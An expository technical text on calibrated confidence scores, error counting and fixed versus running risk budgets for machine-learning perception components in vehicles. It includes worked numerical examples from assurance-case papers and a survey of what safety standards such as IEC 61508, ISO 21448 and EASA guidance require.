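The share of cases in which a vehicle brakes can change for several reasons. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obstacles and raises false alarms in 5% of clear scenes. At a base rate of 1%, the vehicle brakes in 5.85% of cases. If the base rate doubles, it brakes in 6.7% of cases, as it should. But a little dirt on the lens that raises the false alarm rate to 5.9% produces nearly the same result. If a fault halves the share of obstacles that the detector catches, the braking rate falls only to 5.4%, which is easy to miss.

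Fisch and colleagues note that a change in input features is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. Kelly and colleagues found it hard to detect drift because the women screened varied so much from week to week. They estimate that checking a single subgroup, such as one ethnic group, would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

Calibrated scores also give engineers a forecast they can check, because the stated error probabilities of the accepted reports add up to the expected number of errors. With recalibrated scores on the street, the vehicle accepts 6,000 of every 10,000 reports, and about 12 of those are expected to be wrong. If the engineers investigate whenever they count 23 or more errors, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about three of every 1,000 such batches. If the error rate doubled, they would notice it in about six batches out of ten, and more reliably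 with larger batches.

A team that tuned its threshold on validation data also expects 12 errors and can make the same check, but its figure applies only to that threshold and that mix of reports. On the highway, the vehicle accepts bands A, B and C, and the expected number of errors rises to 142 per 10,000 reports. With calibrated scores, the sum adjusts automatically when the threshold or the mix changes, so the engineers don't mistake a harder route for a fault. They can also compare forecast and actual errors in each score range to see where the component has changed.

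Counting errors still depends on finding them. A vehicle can often detect that a "path clear" report was wrong when it gets closer to the obstacle, and engineers can use these detections as labels. Undiscovered errors make the count too low and can hide a real deterioration.

Saerens and colleagues offer a test for changes in base rates that needs no labels. It compares how well the old and newly estimated base rates explain the outputs on new data, and reports a change if the difference is larger than expected by chance. In their simulations with 1,000 cases, the test found a change in all ten runs whenever the true share differed from the training share by at least ten percentage points, and in none when the shares were the same. The test assumes that only the base rate has changed, so a new lens that shifted every score could also trigger it. The correction would then adjust the vehicle's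 probabilities for a change in how common hazards are, even though no such change had happened.

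## Scores and quantitative risk budgets

Engineers can compare the sum of the stated error probabilities with the number of errors they find later. Safety logic can also track that sum while the vehicle is driving and use it to decide how many more reports to accept. This is a risk budget, and whether the scores must be calibrated depends on how the budget works.

### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget limits how many of the reports the vehicle accepts can be wrong, for example to 2 in every 1,000. Engineers can check this limit by counting the wrong reports that pass the threshold in labeled cases, so the scores only need to rank reports well. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sets the threshold for such a limit.

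The limit can apply to accepted reports or to all reports. On the street, the best threshold for the second camera component lets through 12 wrong reports, which is 0.2% of the 6,000 accepted reports and 0.12% of all 10,000. A limit on errors per hour of driving has to use the 0.12% figure, because the hourly report count includes rejected reports.

Bondavalli (2024), in *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems*, also reports errors as a share of all inputs when evaluating classifiers that reject uncertain predictions. On average over three tabular datasets, a decision tree that rejected nothing misclassified 10.4% of inputs. When a second classifier checked the inputs and rejected 13.8% of them, only 1.6% of all inputs were accepted and misclassified.

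### Running budgets

A running budget is an allowance of expected errors for a trip or a day. Each time the vehicle accepts a report, the safety logic subtracts the report's stated error probability from the allowance. When it is gone, the vehicle has to behave more cautiously.

If the error probabilities are correct, their sum over the accepted reports is the expected number of wrong reports, even when errors come in clusters. The sum is also an upper limit on the chance that at least one accepted report is wrong. Adding probabilities across successive frames is therefore valid but pessimistic, since ten frames that miss the same obstacle count as ten errors.

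A risk budget requires the stated probabilities to be right among the accepted reports, which is a different requirement from the one for choosing a threshold. With its best threshold on the street, the second camera component accepts only band A. The stated probabilities predict 6,000 × 0.001 = 6 errors, but 12 occur. Every decision is the best possible from the score, so the miscalibration regret is zero, but the vehicle has used twice as much of its risk budget as it has recorded.

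Doubling every stated probability would correct the risk account on the street. On the highway, where a stop counts as a loss of 10 units and the vehicle accepts bands A, B and C, the stated probabilities predict 36 errors and 142 occur, so the correction factor is almost 4. Engineers who want one risk account for both roads need the calibration curve for all the scores the vehicle accepts on either.

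A single risk budget for all roads is useful because it lets the vehicle take more risk where stopping has worse consequences. Suppose a vehicle receives 10,000 reports on the street and 10,000 on the highway, and may accept at most 154 wrong ones in total.

| Reports that the vehicle accepts | Wrong reports accepted | Errors according to the stated probabilities | Cost of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
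| Bands A and B on both roads | 124 | 32 | 16,500 |
| Band A on the street, bands A to C on the highway | 154 | 42 | 9,000 |

Among the rules that stay within the limit and use the same threshold on both roads, the one in the first row has the lowest cost of stops. Using a separate threshold for each road cuts that cost by almost half.

Engineers who rely on ranking can get the same result by tuning a threshold for each road and counting errors on both. But their total depends on the mix of roads. If all 20,000 reports come from the highway, the same threshold lets through 284 errors. A running budget with calibrated probabilities would reach its limit of 154 after about 10,800 reports. If it used the stated probabilities without correcting them, it would last for almost 43,000 reports and let through about 600 errors.

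It is less clear what the vehicle should do when it reaches the limit. Reaching it does not make the road more dangerous, and braking at every report would cause problems of its own. A vehicle with a large unused allowance late in the day might also accept reports that it should reject. It seems more sensible to keep setting thresholds by cost and to treat an allowance that is shrinking fast as a reason to slow down or leave the highway.

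Calibration on average isn't always enough either. Recalibration gives every report in band A an error probability of 0.2%, although night reports in that band are wrong 6% of the time. For a night drive with 1,000 such reports, the calculated number of expected errors would be 2 instead of 60. The totals are right over many drives, but a budget for each trip needs probabilities that are accurate in that trip's conditions.

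### A budget for a stop-sign detector

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows with a numerical example how a learned component could meet a fixed risk budget. The example belongs in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A vehicle must stop at intersections that have a stop sign, and the component decides from a camera image whether there is one. A dangerous failure occurs when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong.

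The probability of this failure must not exceed 0.002 per sign, and the engineers must be able to claim this with 0.9999 confidence. The vehicle's other safety measures, such as combining several sources of information, further reduce the probability of an actual hazard.

The engineers first test the component on 100,000 images that all contain a stop sign, since only a missed sign is dangerous. A true failure rate of 0.002 would produce about 200 misses. The engineers can rule out such a rate with the required confidence only if they see fewer than 149.

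That calculation assumes the vehicle drives only where the test images are representative, in this case on public streets in Germany. The images may not be representative if the driver crosses into France or German stop signs get a new design. Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside the intended conditions and, because nobody can test all of those, they assume the component fails in every one. This uses 0.0005 of the budget, so the test has to show a failure rate of at most 0.0015.

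They expect out-of-scope use to become more common as signs and streets change. If it reached 0.2%, it would use up the whole risk budget, and even a perfect test result would not be enough.

In the third step, a runtime monitor warns the vehicle about outputs that may be wrong. Suppose it catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%. With so few cases, the engineers can claim only about 30% with a confidence of 0.9999. The 30% figure relaxes the limit for the test to 0.0021.

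The fourth step takes warnings about out-of-scope use into account. The example assumes that half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle has left Germany, which satellite positioning can detect. If this check works 99% of the time, the limit rises to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues would leave more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs out of the calculation, because measuring their performance would require a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, and no such sample exists.

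In Bondavalli's tests on three tabular datasets, a monitor that checked only a classifier's outputs rejected at most 4% of unknown inputs, while one that checked the inputs rejected 82% to 100%. A monitor that catches many ordinary errors may therefore catch almost none on unknown inputs.

The last step accounts for wrong labels in the test data. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, in the worst case each one hides a miss, so the engineers subtract 0.001 from the limit. In the simplest version of the argument, the number of misses must then be below 64 instead of 149.

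| What the argument takes into account | Limit for the tested failure rate | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong | What the added step needs from the confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | Nothing |
| Also out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | Nothing |
| Also runtime warnings about misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 | Ranking and a fixed threshold |
| Also a position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 | Nothing |

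None of the steps needs a probability for an individual image. The monitor in the third step could be an uncertainty wrapper that reports one, but the argument uses only the monitor's diagnostic coverage, the share of misses it catches. A monitor with a well-ranked score and a tuned threshold would work equally well.

The engineers could also directly count the misses that came without a warning, 115 in the example, instead of estimating the monitor separately. A standard binomial calculation then bounds the total probability of a dangerous failure, including out-of-scope use, at about 0.0021. Estimating the misses and the monitor separately gives a higher bound, about 0.0023, because each estimate has its own safety margin. Both bounds exceed the target, so this component would fail either way, but the direct count comes closer and is the simplest form of a fixed budget.

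The vehicle would need a probability for each image if it had to adjust its threshold to each intersection on arrival, or if it combined the camera's output with a map that might be out of date.

Meeting the target doesn't complete the assurance case. Kläs and colleagues also require an argument that the developers have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable, so that a component that comfortably meets its target doesn't keep faults that would be easy to fix.

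### Dividing a budget among uncertain quantities

Engineers usually derive a target like 0.002 by starting with a limit for the whole vehicle and dividing it with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to learned components. The lowest-level quantity in its breakdown is the probability that the component misclassifies a random input, with inputs drawn as often as they would occur in use. This is again a rate over many cases.

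Groß and colleagues consider a division of the acceptable error probability that the vehicle uses while driving. In their platooning example, the leader's tire grip and any other uncertain inputs can each get a fixed share.

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁵, the value they use when a driver is supervising, and the follower's own braking power is also uncertain. Each estimate then gets a share of 5 × 10⁻⁶. If the probability of being unsafe is 6 × 10⁻⁶ for the grip value and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the braking value, safety logic with fixed shares replaces the grip value with the worst case, although the sum is only 7 × 10⁻⁶. Safety logic that adds the probabilities first would accept both values. That amounts to a small running budget, which requires both probabilities to be right, whereas fixed shares require only that each threshold is in the right place.

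Groß and colleagues suggest instead setting a single limit on the safe distance itself, which can reduce the margin more. Suppose an error in either input shifts the required distance by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 meter. With fixed shares, each input needs a margin of about 4.4 meters, or 8.8 meters in all. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 1.41 meters, so a single limit of 10⁻⁵ requires a margin of about 6.0 meters, almost a third less.

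The saving depends on the two errors being independent. If one cause, such as a wrong road temperature, shifts both errors by the same amount, their combined standard deviation is 2 meters. The 6.0-meter margin is then too short in about 0.13% of cases, roughly 130 times the budget. Fixed shares still stay within the budget, because the chance that at least one input is unsafe can't exceed the sum of the two probabilities, however the errors are related. Groß and colleagues leave dependence between components and between successive moments as open problems.

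A design team can therefore choose fixed shares and accept longer gaps between the trucks, or collect joint data on the errors and allow shorter gaps. When limits are near 10⁻⁵, fixed shares look like the better starting point, since few teams could measure how errors that rare are related.

### Dynamic risk assessment

Dynamic risk assessment recalculates risk while the vehicle is driving, usually with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity given the quantities that influence it. Groß and colleagues mention one approach, SINADRA, that estimates how likely a planned maneuver is to end in an accident in the current situation. They suggest using the uncertainty estimates from learned components as an input to it.

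*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network for a simulated platoon whose vehicles read speed-limit signs with a neural network. A monitor called SafeML compares the colors in each image with those in the training images of the sign that the neural network identified. If the difference is statistically significant, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the quality of the sensors to give a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The "critical ML failure" state triggers a fallback to a simpler form of cruise control.

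With the gap and the sensor settings held constant, the tests produced only four different results.

| Image flagged as unfamiliar | Speed within the limit that the vehicle read | Probability of "fully safe" | Probability of "critical ML failure" | Most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 42.5% | 4.1% | Fully safe |
| No | No | 10.2% | 4.0% | Elevated risk |
| Yes | Yes | 2.4% | 54.1% | Critical ML failure |
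| Yes | No | 3.0% | 42.5% | Critical ML failure |

Without the monitor, the vehicle could misread a sign, drive too fast and still get "fully safe" as the most probable state. With the monitor, a flag was enough to trigger the fallback even when the speed and the gap looked normal. Two of the eight images flagged in the reported tests were false alarms, because the neural network had read those signs correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider this harmless because the fallback is safe, but dropping out of close formation often would defeat much of the purpose of a platoon.

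Arshadizadeh and colleagues show that the monitor can change the outcome, but they don't check the probabilities against how often each state occurs, as a running risk budget would require. The flag is a yes-or-no signal, so an image just beyond the limit counts as much as one far beyond it. The fallback depends on which state is most probable, so a top probability of 42.5% has the same effect as one of 54.1%.

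A small error in a network's probability tables can distort a risk budget without changing any decision. Suppose a component misreads 1% of signs, and the monitor flags 40% of the misread signs and 2% of the others. After a flag, the probability of a misreading is about 17%. If the table wrongly puts the false alarm rate at 5%, the calculated probability is about 7.5%. With a threshold of 1%, the vehicle should fall back in both cases, but a risk budget that used the second figure would include less than half of the true risk.

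The probability tables in a Bayesian network often start as expert opinion. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a method for a car that parks itself. The method builds a fault tree of the causes of a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and converts the tree into a Bayesian network. Experts fill in the initial tables. While parking, the car enters its observations, such as rain or poor light, and the network returns a confidence value for the obstacle detector. Data from simulation or operation can refine the tables later.

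This makes the reasoning easy to inspect, which matters a lot in a safety argument. However, when several causes must occur together, the network multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the causes are independent. Until someone has checked the result against outcomes, it is safest to treat the confidence value as a score that may rank situations well.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) uses the example of a neural network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway centerline. The paper assigns a probability distribution to the network's error, a quantity that engineers can check directly. The claim for the whole aircraft is the probability that it stays within a required distance of the line. The paper suggests that such probabilities could also be used to decide when the aircraft should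 switch to another configuration. Both uses require the distribution's probabilities to match the errors that occur.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Safety standards that set numerical targets mostly use failure rates. Kläs and colleagues describe the targets in IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. For a function that works continuously, such as collision avoidance, the target is a failure rate. For one that acts on demand, such as a manual emergency shutdown, it is the probability of failing when needed. These targets apply to a whole safety function, and engineers derive limits for its parts.

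IEC 61508 sets no failure-rate targets for software, because software doesn't fail at random as hardware does. Kläs and colleagues think learned components should have such targets, because faults are likely to remain after development, and testing can estimate how often those faults will appear. Groß and colleagues write that engineers who follow the traditional standards estimate failure probabilities at design time and rarely during operation. IEC 61508 therefore fits a fixed risk budget. The targets it does set are for failure rates, not calibrated confidence, and a budget updated during operation would be new to most engineers who use the standard.

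ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing is broken, for example because an obstacle detector isn't good enough. Bondavalli describes its aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings or from foreseeable misuse. That aim doesn't include a failure rate or calibrated confidence, so developers have to decide how to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. Bondavalli also warns that a confidence score doesn't necessarily indicate the probability of being correct.

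In early 2024, before ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles was published, Bondavalli listed the questions it raised, including how far developers must reduce uncertainty, which safety metrics they should measure and what values are acceptable. These questions suggest that performance should be measured, but they don't specify a failure rate or a calibration test.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is a technical report, a format ISO uses for information rather than requirements. It therefore doesn't oblige developers to show that confidence scores are calibrated or well ranked. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case but doesn't set pass-or-fail limits on performance. A developer could support the case with error counts, calibrated probabilities or both, and would have to justify the choice.

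DIN SPEC 92005, from the German standards institute, comes closest to the view that calibration matters. Arshadizadeh and colleagues describe it as a standard for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning and report that it cites SafeML. It therefore covers the uncertainty estimates a component produces rather than a target failure rate for a safety function. A DIN SPEC doesn't go through the full process for a national standard, and compliance is voluntary.

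In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Its announcement of the second issue highlights learning assurance, explainability and ethics-based assessment. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rules will build on the earlier guidance, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The agency's summaries include neither a target failure rate nor a calibration requirement.

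At least under IEC 61508, a developer can satisfy an assessor more easily by showing a low failure rate with a fixed threshold than by seeking credit for a running risk budget. Credit for a running budget requires showing that the sum of the probabilities can be trusted, and the established targets don't specify what would count as proof.

### Evidence for very rare errors

The stop-sign target is lenient, allowing one failure in 500 signs. About 4,600 error-free test images would support it with a confidence of 0.9999. At the same confidence, a failure limit of 10⁻⁵ would take about 920,000 independent, error-free cases, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ would take ten times as many.

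A fixed budget needs this evidence once, for all accepted cases together, while a running budget needs it for each group of cases with its own stated probability. As with any full calibration curve, most of the effort goes into the safest groups, which matter little for choosing a threshold but can account for most of the sum.

If engineers add upper bounds on the error probabilities instead of estimates, as an uncertainty wrapper does, the sum is very unlikely to understate the risk as long as conditions stay the same. However, the vehicle will stop accepting reports before it has used half of its real budget. For band A, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.45%, compared with a true error probability of 0.2%, so a vehicle with an allowance of 12 errors could accept about 2,700 reports from band A instead of 6,000.

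Companies can collect much of the data in shadow mode, in which a component runs in ordinary vehicles without controlling them. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose sorting these results by driving situation, such as clear weather by day or fog at dawn, and counting successes and failures separately for each. If the vehicle is 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The overall failure rate is the average over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

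The method was tested on a standard object detector and public driving images. The detector found 65.3% of the 24,650 people in the images and about the same share in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. To keep small samples from producing extreme values, the method adds one imaginary person found and one missed, which gives an estimate of 25% for those foggy conditions. The true figure could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 44%.

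An overall limit would barely reflect this weakness. If the detector had missed all 22 people in the fog, the overall share of people detected would have dropped by only 0.02 percentage points. Separate counts for each situation show the problem, but they depend on identifying the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues simulated errors in identifying the weather by counting some clear-day results as fog results. Even a small share of misplaced results made the detector look noticeably better in fog than it was.

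They suggest that engineers respond to such results by restricting where the vehicle may drive or collecting more data for the weak situation. If fog needed its own limit of 10⁻⁵, engineers would need about 920,000 error-free cases in fog, and the test set had 22. With so little data, neither tuning the threshold nor recalibrating the score could show that the system meets the limit, so the vehicle would have to treat fog itself as a reason for the fallback.
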